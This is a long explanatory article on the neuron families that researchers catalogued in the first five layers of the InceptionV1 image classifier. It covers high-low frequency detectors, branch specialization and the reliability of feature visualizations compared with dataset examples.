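# Unexpected feature families in the early layers of InceptionV1

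## InceptionV1, its early layers, and the hand-built features that came before

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, including dog breeds, vehicles and household objects. Researchers at Google and two American universities introduced it in 2014. In 2020 and 2021, a group at OpenAI sorted the 1,056 neurons in its first five layers into families. A neuron here is a learned detector that the network applies at every position in the image, and a feature is the image property that makes it respond. Many families contained detectors that researchers in the field would have expected, such as edge detectors. Others were surprising, especially the high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine texture meets a smooth region.

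The unexpected families raise three questions. How did the researchers identify them, and does the evidence support their labels? Were the features new, or had engineers and vision scientists already described them under other names? Does finding and naming a feature amount to understanding it? Answering any of these takes some knowledge of how the network computes and of the features people designed by hand before networks learned their own.

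### Convolution, receptive fields and spatial frequency

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each of its neurons has a small grid of weights called a filter. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter and repeats this until it has one sum for every position.

MIT's *Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes, applies a filter with weights −1, +1 and −1 to a row of ten pixels, 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, where 1 is bright and 0 is dark. Centring the filter on each pixel in turn gives 0 −1 0 −1 0 −2 1 −1 0 0. The only positive result is at the seventh pixel, which is the only bright pixel with a dark neighbour on each side. The filter detects isolated bright pixels because it adds the value of the centre pixel and subtracts the values of its two neighbours.

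The step after the sum, called ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In the example, it leaves a 1 at the seventh pixel and zeros everywhere else. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced InceptionV1 in *Going deeper with convolutions* and put a ReLU after every convolution in the network.

A colour image has three values at each pixel, and the layers after the first take as their input all the maps that the previous layer produced. A filter therefore has a separate grid of weights for each input map, or channel. Written out, the output of neuron k at position (i, j) is

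y_k(i, j) = max(0, b_k + Σ_c Σ_(u,v) w_k(c, u, v) · x_c(i + u, j + v))

where x_c is input channel c, the offsets u and v run over the cells of the grid, w_k holds the weights and b_k is a constant. A positive weight means that activity in the earlier neuron, at that offset, excites the later one. A negative weight means that it inhibits the later one.

The receptive field of a neuron is the part of the original image that can affect its output at one position. In the first layer, it is the patch under the filter. A neuron in the second layer combines outputs that each depend on their own patch, so its receptive field is larger, and receptive fields keep growing with depth. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), an earlier study of the same network, gives this growth as one reason why later layers can respond to whole objects.

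Spatial frequency measures how finely brightness varies across an image. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels have a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel, and stripes that repeat every 40 pixels have a tenth of that. Photographs mix many frequencies, in proportions that differ from place to place. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) shows a hummingbird in sharp focus against a blurred background. Brightness rises and falls over short distances across the tiny feathers of the head, so the head is a high-frequency region, while brightness changes only gradually across the background. The head and the background would still meet at a frequency boundary even if they had the same average colour and brightness.

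### The layout of the network

Szegedy and colleagues trained InceptionV1 on about 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and entered it in the 2014 ImageNet challenge. Entrants could make five guesses for each image, and an error meant that none of the five was right. InceptionV1 won with an error rate of 6.67%, achieved by combining the predictions of seven copies of the network on 144 crops of each image. One copy with one crop had an error rate of 10.07%, which is a fairer measure of the single network whose internals later researchers studied.

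The first five layers, which the OpenAI group called early vision, are these:

| Layer | Neurons | Positions per neuron | Filter size | Widest receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 112 × 112 | 7×7 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 56 × 56 | 1×1 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 56 × 56 | 3×3 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 256 | 28 × 28 | mixed | 59 |
| mixed3b | 480 | 28 × 28 | mixed | 91 |

The filter sizes and the spacing between positions determine the size of each receptive field. The input image is 224 pixels wide, and even at the end of early vision, a neuron's output can depend on at most about two fifths of that width. The number of positions falls because the network shrinks its maps by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window.

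A 1×1 filter, as in conv2d1, covers a single position, so it can combine the channels there but cannot compare neighbouring positions.

The layers mixed3a and mixed3b are what Szegedy and colleagues called Inception modules. Each module has four branches that process the same input in parallel. One applies 1×1 filters, another 3×3 filters, another 5×5 filters, and the last does max-pooling followed by 1×1 filters. The module stacks their outputs into one layer. In mixed3a the four branches supply 64, 128, 32 and 32 neurons, in that order, and in mixed3b they supply 128, 192, 96 and 64. The design was meant to process visual information at several scales at once and let the next layer use all of them.

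Large filters need many weights when the input has many channels. The input to mixed3a has 192, so a single 5×5 filter applied directly would need 4,800 weights. The designers therefore placed a bottleneck, a set of 1×1 filters that reduces the number of channels, before the 3×3 and 5×5 filters. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3a, the bottleneck has 16 channels, so each 5×5 filter needs only 400 weights. The count of 1,056 neurons excludes the bottlenecks inside the two modules. The branches also matter for the families, because neurons with similar functions tend to occur in the same branch, as Voss and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization*.

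### Features that people chose

Before convolutional networks became standard, a typical image recognition system worked in two stages. A person designed a procedure for turning an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a learning algorithm then fitted a classifier to those numbers. Only the classifier learned from examples. Four kinds of hand-built feature are enough to show what these systems measured.

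The Gabor filter is the one closest to what InceptionV1 learned. It is a grid of weights that looks like a small patch of stripes fading out towards the rim. IEEE's *Gabor filters* defines it as a Gaussian envelope (a bell curve in two dimensions) combined with a sinusoidal wave. In its simplest form the weight at point (x, y) is

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ) + φ)

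σ sets the size of the patch, f the frequency of the stripes and θ their orientation. Changing φ shifts the stripes sideways, so the centre can hold a bright bar, a dark bar or an edge. An engineer would build a bank of these filters, covering several orientations and frequencies, and run each one over the image. In the textbook chapter *Filter Banks*, Torralba, Isola and Freeman show that even simple operations on the outputs, such as squaring them, yield useful descriptions of an image.

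A Gabor bank measures how much an image varies at given frequencies and orientations at each location. At the hummingbird's outline, the high-frequency filters would respond on one side and barely respond on the other. Comparing these responses would reveal the change in frequency, but no single filter in the bank makes that comparison.

Networks learn similar filters through training. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues report in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020) that the model's first layer consists mostly of rough Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. The Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite signs. The pairing is useful because ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so a filter for dark-to-bright edges outputs zero at a bright-to-dark edge, which the opposite filter can detect.

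SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, describes the image around selected points. The method in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) first blurs the image to different degrees and subtracts neighbouring versions from one another. A point becomes a candidate keypoint if the difference there is higher than at all 26 neighbours in position and scale, or lower than at all of them. An image of 500 by 500 pixels typically yields about 2,000 stable keypoints. Around each keypoint, the program measures the gradient, meaning the direction and steepness of the change in brightness, at 16 × 16 sample points. It groups these into 16 blocks and totals the gradients in eight directions within each block, which gives 128 numbers per keypoint. To recognise an object, the program compares these numbers with those of keypoints from known objects and requires at least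 three matches that agree on where the object is and how it is turned.

SIFT therefore records how steeply and in which directions brightness changes in each part of a small neighbourhood. If half of that neighbourhood lay on sharp feathers and half on blur, the totals for the feathered half would be larger, and a classifier could use the difference. But none of the 128 numbers represents a change of frequency, and one strong edge can produce as large a total as a patch of fine texture.

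Dalal and Triggs applied a related idea to whole human figures. In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (HOG, 2005), they covered the image with a dense grid, built a histogram of gradient directions in each cell and adjusted the histograms for local contrast. The method separated pedestrians from other images almost perfectly on an existing test set, so they assembled a harder one with more than 1,800 annotated people. HOG measures the arrangement of edge directions, which is close to an outline, and captures little about what lies on either side of it.

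A colour histogram is simpler still. It divides the range of possible colours into bins and counts the pixels that fall into each. The counts change little when an object turns or is partly hidden, so they were convenient for finding known objects. But they contain no information about position, so a colour histogram cannot show where one colour gives way to another. A flag with red on the left and green on the right has the same histogram as its mirror image. Other researchers of the period wrote programs to find boundaries of texture and colour, and their work is the most relevant to whether the network's features were new.

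The change from designed to learned features was quick. ImageNet also ran a contest in object detection, in which a program must draw a box around each object. The 2013 winners used Fisher vectors, which pool many local descriptors into one long list of numbers, and scored 22.6% on the contest's measure of precision. A year later the top three teams all used convolutional networks, and Szegedy and colleagues won with 43.9%, helped by additional training images.

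The designer of a hand-built feature has to define it, but a learned filter is only a grid of numbers, so anyone who wants a definition has to work it out after training. Training adjusted InceptionV1's weights to classify images more accurately. Nobody optimised any neuron to detect curves, but *Curve detectors* describes a set of neurons that do.

### The Circuits thread

Distill, an online journal that experimented with new forms of scientific publishing, took up that task in March 2020 with a series called the Circuits thread. The organisers proposed to study each of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to go through one at a time, and to trace the connections between them. They invited short articles on single circuits or small families of features, along with critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields, and asked readers to treat the contents as early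 exploratory research.

Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, all at OpenAI, published the opening essay, *Zoom In*, on 10 March 2020. Olah had started trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018. *Zoom In* made three claims. The first is that features are the basic unit of neural networks, and that each corresponds to a neuron or a combination of neurons. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained for different tasks.

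"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called these claims speculative and compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. It also proposed judging its own work by a standard borrowed from natural science, that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights change.

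InceptionV1 was already old by then. It predates batch normalisation and Adam, which made deep networks much easier to train, and networks with explicit branches have since become less common. Researchers still study it because so much is already known about its parts, not for its accuracy. For instance, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) used a newer method of extracting features to examine its later branches.

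The OpenAI group saw early vision as the natural place to start because it is close to the input, its circuits are only a few layers deep, and it has about a tenth of the network's neurons. The catalogue of those neurons grew out of Olah's project to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in InceptionV1.

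## The catalogue of 1,056 neurons sorted into families

Olah and colleagues published their catalogue in 2020 and released the family assignments for each layer as data files. To understand a neuron, they looked at its feature visualization, an image that a program generates by starting from noise and adjusting it until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. They compared this with dataset examples, real photographs that activate the neuron strongly. They also read the weights from the previous layer to work out what the neuron was made from, and the weights to the next layer to work out how the network used it.

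What activates a neuron does not always match how later layers use it. Some neurons in mixed3a appear to detect triangles, and the lines feeding into them fit that label. But the next layers seem to use them mostly as detectors of several edges at once, or together with other neurons to find convex outlines. The label "triangle detector" therefore describes what makes these neurons fire much more than their role in the network.

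The group looked at many of the neurons for only a few minutes, while the curve detectors and the high-low frequency detectors each became the subject of a whole article. A label in the catalogue can therefore rest on a quick look or on months of work. The online version showed each neuron's 50 strongest connections to the layer before and to the layer after, so that readers could check that the published circuits were not hand-picked.

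### Why neurons come in families

A family is a set of features in one layer that detect variants of the same thing, often a dozen versions at different orientations or in different colours. The network's design partly explains why there are so many. Convolution lets one neuron detect a pattern at any position, but InceptionV1 has no equivalent for rotation. A filter that responds to horizontal edges misses vertical ones, so training has to produce a separate neuron for each orientation.

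*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), another article in the Circuits thread, treats such families as transformed copies of a single feature, connected by weights with a matching symmetry. Equivariance means that changing the input, such as by rotating it, changes the network's activity in a correspondingly simple way. As a curve rotates, one curve detector stops firing and the next one starts. *Curve detectors* examines ten of these neurons in mixed3b, which together cover all orientations.

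The range of orientations a family has to cover depends on the symmetry of the pattern it detects. Line detectors need to span only 180 degrees because a straight line looks the same after half a turn, while curve detectors need to span 360 degrees because a curve looks the same only after a full turn.

Some families have a fairly exact definition: one member's pattern, when rotated, should match another's. Other families, such as the various textures, have no comparable rule and depend on a looser resemblance.

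### From edges to object boundaries

The table lists the main families in each layer, with counts where the published sources give them.

| Layer | Neurons | Main families | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrast | 28 Gabor filters; the two families make up about 85% |
| conv2d1 | 64 | low frequency, Gabor, complex Gabor, colour contrast, multicolour, colour, hatch | |
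| conv2d2 | 192 | lines, tiny curves, corners, textures, texture contrast, colour contrast, colour centre-surround | lines about 25% |
| mixed3a | 256 | high-low frequency, black-and-white versus colour, brightness gradients, curves, small circles and eyes, triangles, fur precursors | 15 high-low frequency (6%); 9 black-and-white versus colour (4%) |
| mixed3b | 480 | boundaries, curves and shapes made from them, divots, fur, small heads, colour centre-surround | 30 curve-related (6%), including 10 curve detectors |

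The first layer contained few unexpected features. Most of its neurons were Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors, the two families that Olah and colleagues had found in the first layer of every vision model they had examined. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) counts 28 Gabor filters. *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, a review in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, puts the two families together at 85% of the layer, which implies that colour-contrast detectors are nearly as common as Gabor filters. InceptionV1's versions were messier than those of other models, and Olah and colleagues guessed that this was because the training signal had reached the first layer only weakly.

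Complex Gabor detectors appear in conv2d1. Unlike ordinary Gabor filters, they respond to an edge whichever side is dark, and they tolerate small shifts in its position. Each one adds the outputs of several Gabor filters with similar orientations, including the opposite-signed pairs from the first layer. For example, if a dark-to-bright edge produces outputs of 3 and 0 from the two filters in a pair, and a bright-to-dark edge produces 0 and 3, the sum is 3 in both cases. This family was also familiar, because neuroscientists have long known of cells in the visual cortex with this tolerance, called complex cells.

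The filters in conv2d2 cover 3 × 3 positions, so its neurons can combine adjacent pieces of a pattern. About a quarter of them respond more to a single long line than to a patch of stripes. Others respond to corners, to lines that spread apart, or to tiny curves made of short Gabor segments, and one responds to a very small circle. These detectors are still crude and fire moderately at incomplete versions of their patterns. For example, an edge detector responds somewhat to a small curve tangent to its edge. A handful of neurons fire when the two sides of their receptive field contain different textures.

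The variety increases sharply in mixed3a. Brightness-gradient neurons respond where light shades into dark, and small-circle and eye detectors combine the curves and circles of the previous layer. The layer also contains the fifteen high-low frequency detectors, and four larger ones are just beyond early vision, in mixed4a. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* contrasts this family with the curve detectors. Biologists had already found cells in animals that respond to curves, and it is easy to imagine how edge detectors could combine to detect curves and why that would be useful. The researchers had no such reason to expect a detector for a change in frequency.

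Neurons in mixed3b respond to both simple and sophisticated things. Some still detect a spot of one colour surrounded by another. Others respond to very small heads, which Olah and colleagues thought hardly belonged among "early" or "low-level" features. Boundary detectors are one of the most striking changes in the layer. They combine several cues, including input from the high-low frequency detectors, although in feature visualizations they look like more edge or curve detectors. They respond to a change in colour or frequency largely regardless of its direction. Olah and colleagues suggested that the high-low frequency detectors exist to support the boundary detectors, because training creates early features only if later ones can use them.

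Curves are the other large theme of mixed3b. Its thirty curve-related neurons include detectors for double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes. The layer also has divot detectors, which respond to small notches, and "evolute" detectors, which respond to curves that face away from the centre of the receptive field. Olah and colleagues borrowed the word evolute from geometry because they had no existing name for this arrangement. Another family responds to fur that parts in a particular direction, like hair on a head. The group thought this family was probably specific to ImageNet, which has many dog categories.

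Researchers already knew that the first layers of different networks contain the same two families. Olah and colleagues were surprised that later layers also fall into families, and that those families recur in other models.

### Colour across the five layers

Several of the families concern colour, which different layers represent in different ways. A colour-contrast detector in conv2d0 compares the red, green and blue values on the two sides of a small patch. For instance, a filter can detect blue beside yellow by having positive weights for blue and negative weights for red and green on one side, with the signs reversed on the other. The two sides cancel on a patch of uniform colour, so the neuron does not activate.

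From the neurons in the catalogue, Dey and colleagues expected the first layer to contrast green with purple, orange with blue, green with red, and blue with red. Most of these pairs are roughly complementary, meaning the two colours are opposite each other on the colour wheel. Animal vision has a similar arrangement, called colour opponency, in which one colour excites a cell and another inhibits it.

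The second layer cannot compare neighbouring positions, so it mixes contrast signals from the first layer. This produces colour-contrast detectors that tolerate more variation in the input, along with neurons that respond to one or several colours. Conv2d2 adds centre-surround detectors, which respond to one colour in the middle of the receptive field and a different colour around it. Both colour-contrast and centre-surround detectors continue through the last two layers.

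Colour-contrast neurons in earlier layers compare one colour with another, while many of the new ones in mixed3a compare colour with the absence of colour. A black-and-white detector, for example, has almost entirely negative weights from colour features, so any strong colour suppresses it.

A filter in the first layer could not do this. Grey means that the red, green and blue values are equal, and a weighted sum of the three cannot detect whether they are equal. If a shift towards blue lowers the sum, the opposite shift, towards yellow, raises it. The network first needs separate detectors for different colours, and a later neuron can then respond when none of them fires. Two layers would be enough in principle, so this does not explain why the family appears only in the fourth.

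Knowing that a photograph has no colour may help to classify it. Olah and colleagues suggested that black-and-white pictures could be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others, and pointed to a neuron that detects black-and-white portraits.

The boundary detectors in mixed3b use colour even more abstractly. They depend much less on which colours are present than on whether the colour changes, so a change from red to green and a change from green to red both count as evidence of a boundary between objects.

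### How seriously to take the categories

Olah and colleagues described the families as ad hoc, human-defined collections for dividing up and discussing the work. They suspected that some families were real, but they regarded many others as categories of convenience or had low confidence in them. They also asked whether a better taxonomy existed, and whether theirs was useful to people but "ultimately somewhat arbitrary". The reviewer at Dynamically Typed, who otherwise admired the work, singled out that last possibility.

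Neurons in mixed3b were the hardest to describe. Many could not be explained simply in terms of lines, colours or textures, but were not yet specific to an object either. Some seemed to be an early step towards detecting an animal's body part but still responded to many other things.

Olah and colleagues defended sorting neurons without a theory by citing Dmitri Mendeleev, who is said to have discovered the periodic table by writing each element's properties on a card and rearranging the cards. They acknowledged that some historians doubt this story. They also noted that biologists classified species long before genetics and the theory of evolution gave those classifications a foundation.

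Both precedents show that sorting can be worthwhile before anyone knows why it works, but not that a particular scheme is correct, since many early classifications turned out to be wrong. Chemists came to accept Mendeleev's table largely because elements discovered later fitted its gaps. The curve family had a related success when Liv Gorton, an independent researcher, applied a newer method in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) and found many curve detectors that a search of individual neurons had missed.

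Neurons can also be labelled automatically, which might seem more objective. Network Dissection, a method from MIT CSAIL, uses Broden, a collection of images in which regions showing many different concepts are already outlined. It compares the regions where a neuron fires with these outlines and labels the neuron with the concept that fits best. It labelled one neuron in a late layer of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, "stairways".

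Olah and colleagues' labels for neurons in mixed3b often differed from those produced by Network Dissection. Neurons whose dataset examples suggested a curve, divot, boundary or eye detector had automatic labels for something else, with which they correlated only weakly. Often the label was an object that such an early layer seemed unlikely to recognise. For example, neuron 372 correlated best with cats, but it appeared to respond to whiskers pointing left.

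The whisker case points to a limit of Network Dissection, which can only choose from the concepts in its collection. If the right concept is missing, it returns whichever one overlaps best. Cats have whiskers, so a whisker detector will fire on pictures of cats. People can invent labels that fit more closely, such as "evolute", but most labels in the catalogue have no equivalent of the correlation score that shows when an automatic label fits badly. The disagreement is therefore evidence against the automatic labels for these neurons, but it does not establish that the human labels are right.

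Dey and colleagues tried to recover the structure of the first two layers without using the families. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network, recorded each layer's activity at one random position per photograph, and used standard statistical methods to find the main dimensions along which the activity varied. They then generated images to show what changed along each dimension.

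Independent component analysis, which is used to separate a mixture of signals into statistically independent sources, recovered all seven expected dimensions in each layer. Three were the frequency, angle and phase of the Gabor filters, where phase determines which side of an edge is dark. The other four were the colour contrasts. Principal component analysis, a more common method, missed the green-red contrast in both layers and Gabor frequency in the first.

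This is modest support for the catalogue. The list of expected dimensions came from the catalogue itself, and people decided whether each series of images showed one of them. Dey and colleagues warned that someone looking for a particular change is more likely to see it. They also made no predictions for the less familiar second-layer families, such as hatch and multicolour, and did not test the later layers, where the surprising families are.

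Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, tested mixed3b using 32 versions of each photograph, made from 16 rotations with and without a mirror flip. Gorton trained a model with a large set of learned features to predict the layer's activity for all 32 versions from its activity for the original alone. Each feature is a combination of neurons, and the model records how it changes under every rotation and flip.

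To compare two features, Gorton tried every rotation and flip of one and kept the best match with the other, so a curve that opens to the left could count as similar to one that opens upward. A program then arranged the features on a map with similar ones close together, and they formed clusters that largely matched the families proposed in 2020. A standard sparse autoencoder, which also rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of learned features but uses only the original images, gave a map with less distinct borders between families.

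The similarity score ignores orientation, so by design it should group family members that differ only by a rotation. It does not force different families apart, so their separation is the informative part of the result. The comparison with the standard autoencoder is harder to interpret because that model's map used an ordinary similarity score that did not allow for rotation, which could partly explain the difference in sharpness.

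The families are also not always clearly separate. One cluster on Gorton's map contains divots and corners, and its members range continuously from angular to curved, so two careful people could draw the line between families in different places.

### Families that share a branch

The neurons' positions in the network provide a different kind of evidence. In an ordinary layer, the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, so a curve detector could have any number. But mixed3a and mixed3b each have four branches, and a neuron in one branch has no access to what the others compute until the module combines their outputs. If the families were only a convenience for people, their members should be scattered across the branches roughly in proportion to each branch's size.

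*Branch Specialization* found two groups of neurons that each sit entirely in one branch. All nine black-and-white versus colour detectors in mixed3a are in the 5×5 branch, which holds only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. Random placement would put about one of the nine there, and the probability of all nine landing there is about 1 in 400 million (32/256 × 31/255 × 30/254 and so on, for nine terms). In mixed3b, all thirty curve-related neurons are in the 5×5 branch, which holds 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. Random placement would put about six there, and the probability of all thirty landing there is below 1 in 10²⁰.

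These figures need some allowance because the researchers did not choose these families for a test in advance. Olah first noticed the pattern while browsing neurons in an early version of Microscope, a tool that Ludwig Schubert had built. But even with a generous correction for 400 possible pairings of a family with a branch, the chance of a coincidence as extreme as the one for black-and-white detectors would still be about one in a million.

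A subtler problem is that neurons in the same branch have consecutive numbers, so anyone labelling a layer in order sees them side by side and may be inclined to give neighbours the same label. This could have affected some borderline cases, but it is unlikely to explain all thirty curve-related neurons.

Voss and colleagues proposed that specialisation grows through feedback during training. The early part of a branch learns to produce signals that the later part can use, and the later part comes to rely on them. The bottlenecks make this plausible. Every neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3a has to work from the same 16 channels, and neurons that need similar inputs can share them more efficiently. The 5×5 branch of mixed3b also fits this explanation, since it has disproportionately many boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which use some of the same components as curves. Counting through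 the four branches in order places neuron 372, the probable whisker detector, in this branch too.

Filter size is an alternative explanation. The 5×5 branch has the largest filters in each module, and a curve may need more room than a patch of texture. Voss and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing mixed3a and mixed3b, which both contain curve and colour detectors and process the image at the same scale. If filter size alone decided where features formed, the 5×5 branch of mixed3a should contain curve detectors and that of mixed3b should contain colour detectors, but neither does. Filter size is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although Voss and colleagues acknowledged that it may contribute.

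Further support comes from AlexNet, which its designers split into two halves to train it on two graphics processors. In the first layer, one half developed black-and-white Gabor filters and the other developed low-frequency colour detectors. Voss and colleagues found the same division when they retrained the network, when they split the first layers of other designs in two, and when they trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. The pattern was much less clear in AlexNet's later layers, where they saw what looked like dozens of small clusters but could not be confident that these were more than noise.

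Voss and colleagues also looked for the division in the first two layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They analysed the sizes of the weights between these layers, ignoring their signs. The main pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, which shows that the two kinds connect to different neurons in the next layer. The second pattern appeared to separate high from low frequencies, which suggested that a layer with more than two branches might divide by frequency as well as colour. A small model with four branches in its first layer did so, with one branch for fine black-and-white patterns, one for coarse colour and two for intermediate frequencies.

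In a commentary on the article, University of Edinburgh neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes found it striking that no branch had needed special instructions. They wrote that many of their colleagues would expect each specialised area of the cortex to require its own developmental mechanism.

Bozoukov later found examples of specialisation in all five modules from mixed4a to mixed4e, mostly in the 5×5 branches. Gorton analysed single branches in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* to save computation, but according to a later note in the paper, features spread across branches far more than she had assumed. Counting the neurons in each branch would miss such features. The two striking counts concern colour and curves, and Voss and colleagues gave no comparable figure for the high-low frequency detectors.

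## What makes the neurons fire, and how far pictures of features can be trusted

The branch counts are evidence that some neurons belong together, but they do not show what those neurons detect. To find out, researchers have to look at which images activate a neuron and which do not. The high-low frequency detectors are a good case to examine because their label is so specific. The OpenAI group studied the responses of the fifteen detectors in mixed3a using optimised images, photographs and artificial patterns.

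### Images optimised to activate a neuron

To make a feature visualization, a program starts with random noise and calculates how the neuron's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. If a(x) is the activation for image x, each step replaces x with

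x + η · ∇a(x)

where ∇a(x), the gradient, lists the effect of each pixel and η sets the size of the step. On its own, this procedure tends to produce images that look like noise. Researchers therefore add constraints, known as regularisation. For example, the program may shift and rotate the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that survive small changes can build up.

The optimised images for the high-low frequency detectors all have fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other. The direction of the boundary differs from neuron to neuron.

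A single optimised image reveals one way of activating a neuron, and there may be others. To look for them, the program can optimise several images at once and add a diversity term, which rewards differences between them. It then maximises

a(x₁) + … + a(xₙ) + λ · D(x₁, …, xₙ)

where D grows as the images become less alike and λ sets how much this counts. The method can expose neurons with several unrelated uses. One neuron in mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and its visualizations contain all of these. For neuron 136 in mixed3a, by contrast, every image in the batch kept the contrast between fine and smooth. Other patterns did form along the boundary, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* attributes them to parts of the image that probably have little effect on the neuron. The researchers were "reasonably confident" that sensitivity to anything else would have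 left signs in the batch.

That confidence applies only to strong responses. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) point out that a pattern that activates a neuron at 70% of its maximum may never appear in an optimised image. Such a pattern could still be common in photographs and account for much of what the neuron does.

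Optimised images also activate neurons far more strongly than photographs do, almost always by about a factor of ten in the neurons that Borowski and colleagues tested. When they stopped the optimisation early, at the level that strongly activating photographs reach, the images had weak colours and hardly any recognisable pattern. The vivid images in publications therefore reflect a level of activity that the neuron does not normally reach.

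### Photographs that activate the neuron most

Dataset examples come from the images the network was built to handle. A program runs the training photographs through the network, records a neuron's activation at every position, and keeps the crops with the highest values. For neuron 136, these crops included a microphone grille and the small rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick, both in sharp focus against a blurred background.

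The neuron also fired where an MP3 player's brushed metal finish met its shiny screen, and at the text of a watermark. The metal and the screen are both in focus, and a watermark lies on top of the photograph, where no object begins or ends. "Detects a change of frequency" is therefore a better label than "detects a sharp object in front of a blurred background", though both fit the earlier crops. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* concludes that these neurons often fire at object boundaries but are not boundary detectors.

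Features rarely occur alone in photographs. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a feather detector, whose top photographs would mostly show birds. A viewer could not easily tell whether the neuron responded to the feathers, the beak, the claws or the blue sky. Optimised images were meant to solve this, since nothing forces a beak to appear alongside the feathers.

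Top examples are also a tiny sample of a neuron's behavior. A neuron in mixed3a gives 784 outputs per image (28 × 28 positions), or about 940 million over 1.2 million training photographs. The 50 strongest crops would cover about one in 19 million of those outputs, so they could not show how the neuron responds to other crops.

### Artificial patterns and tuning curves

Neuroscientists have long studied cells by varying one property of a stimulus and plotting the response as a tuning curve. The OpenAI group adopted this method partly because Brian Wandell, a vision scientist, had criticized them in 2019 for not using it.

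For the high-low frequency detectors, the researchers generated images with a fine pattern in one half and a coarse pattern in the other. They rotated the images through all orientations and varied the ratio between the two frequencies to check that the effect of orientation did not depend on one particular pair of patterns.

Each detector responded clearly to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered all 360 degrees. They need the full circle, as curve detectors do, because a 180-degree rotation swaps the fine side with the smooth side. If the fifteen preferred orientations were evenly spaced, they would be 24 degrees apart.

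This is the strongest evidence for the label from the neurons' responses. The artificial patterns contain no feathers, microphones or blurred backgrounds, so the neurons can fire without them. The test could also have counted against the label, because the patterns would have had little effect if the neurons had been responding to sharp objects in general.

A tuning curve covers only the properties someone chose to vary, so it can miss others that optimised images reveal. In the optimised images, the fine texture appears only in greens and magentas. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* suggests that this may be because some of the neurons feeding the detectors are also slightly activated by bright versions of those colours. Patterns that varied only in orientation and frequency would not have revealed this link to colour.

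### What a "causal link" amounts to

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* makes a stronger claim for feature visualization than for dataset examples. It argues that every pixel that has changed from the initial noise is there because it made the neuron activate more strongly, and that "this establishes a causal link". Olah and colleagues make the same argument about curve detectors in *Zoom In*.

In a narrow sense this is right, because the program intervenes on the image and the activation rises as a result. But the regularisation also affects the pixels, and Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, note that it may make the images less faithful to the neuron. More seriously, what causes very high activation in an optimised image may not be what usually causes activation in photographs.

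Two neurons can respond differently even if the same inputs maximise and minimise them. Suppose two neurons each take inputs p and q, which range from 0 to 1. One computes 0.9p + 0.1q and the other computes 0.1p + 0.9q. Both reach their maximum of 1 when p and q are both 1, and their minimum of 0 when both are 0, so optimisation would produce identical pictures for them. Yet if p is 1 and q is 0, the first neuron's output is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

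Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove general results of this kind. Someone who knows the images that produce a neuron's highest and lowest activations, and knows those two values, can predict its activation for any other image to within half the range by always guessing the midpoint. For neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer to whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. These limits also apply to simple weighted sums with more than one input.

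These worst-case results show that for any neuron, some other possible neuron would have the same pictures and behave very differently, but not whether or how often training produces such misleading neurons. People might still predict the behaviour of real neurons well from their visualizations, and several experiments have tested whether they can.

### Predicting a neuron's response from pictures

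Borowski and colleagues ran the first of these experiments on the intermediate layers of InceptionV1. A participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least, alongside two new photographs, one from each extreme. The participant had to choose which photograph would strongly activate the neuron. The example images were either optimised or taken from ImageNet. To make the task as easy as they could, the researchers used strongly activating test photographs that ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000.

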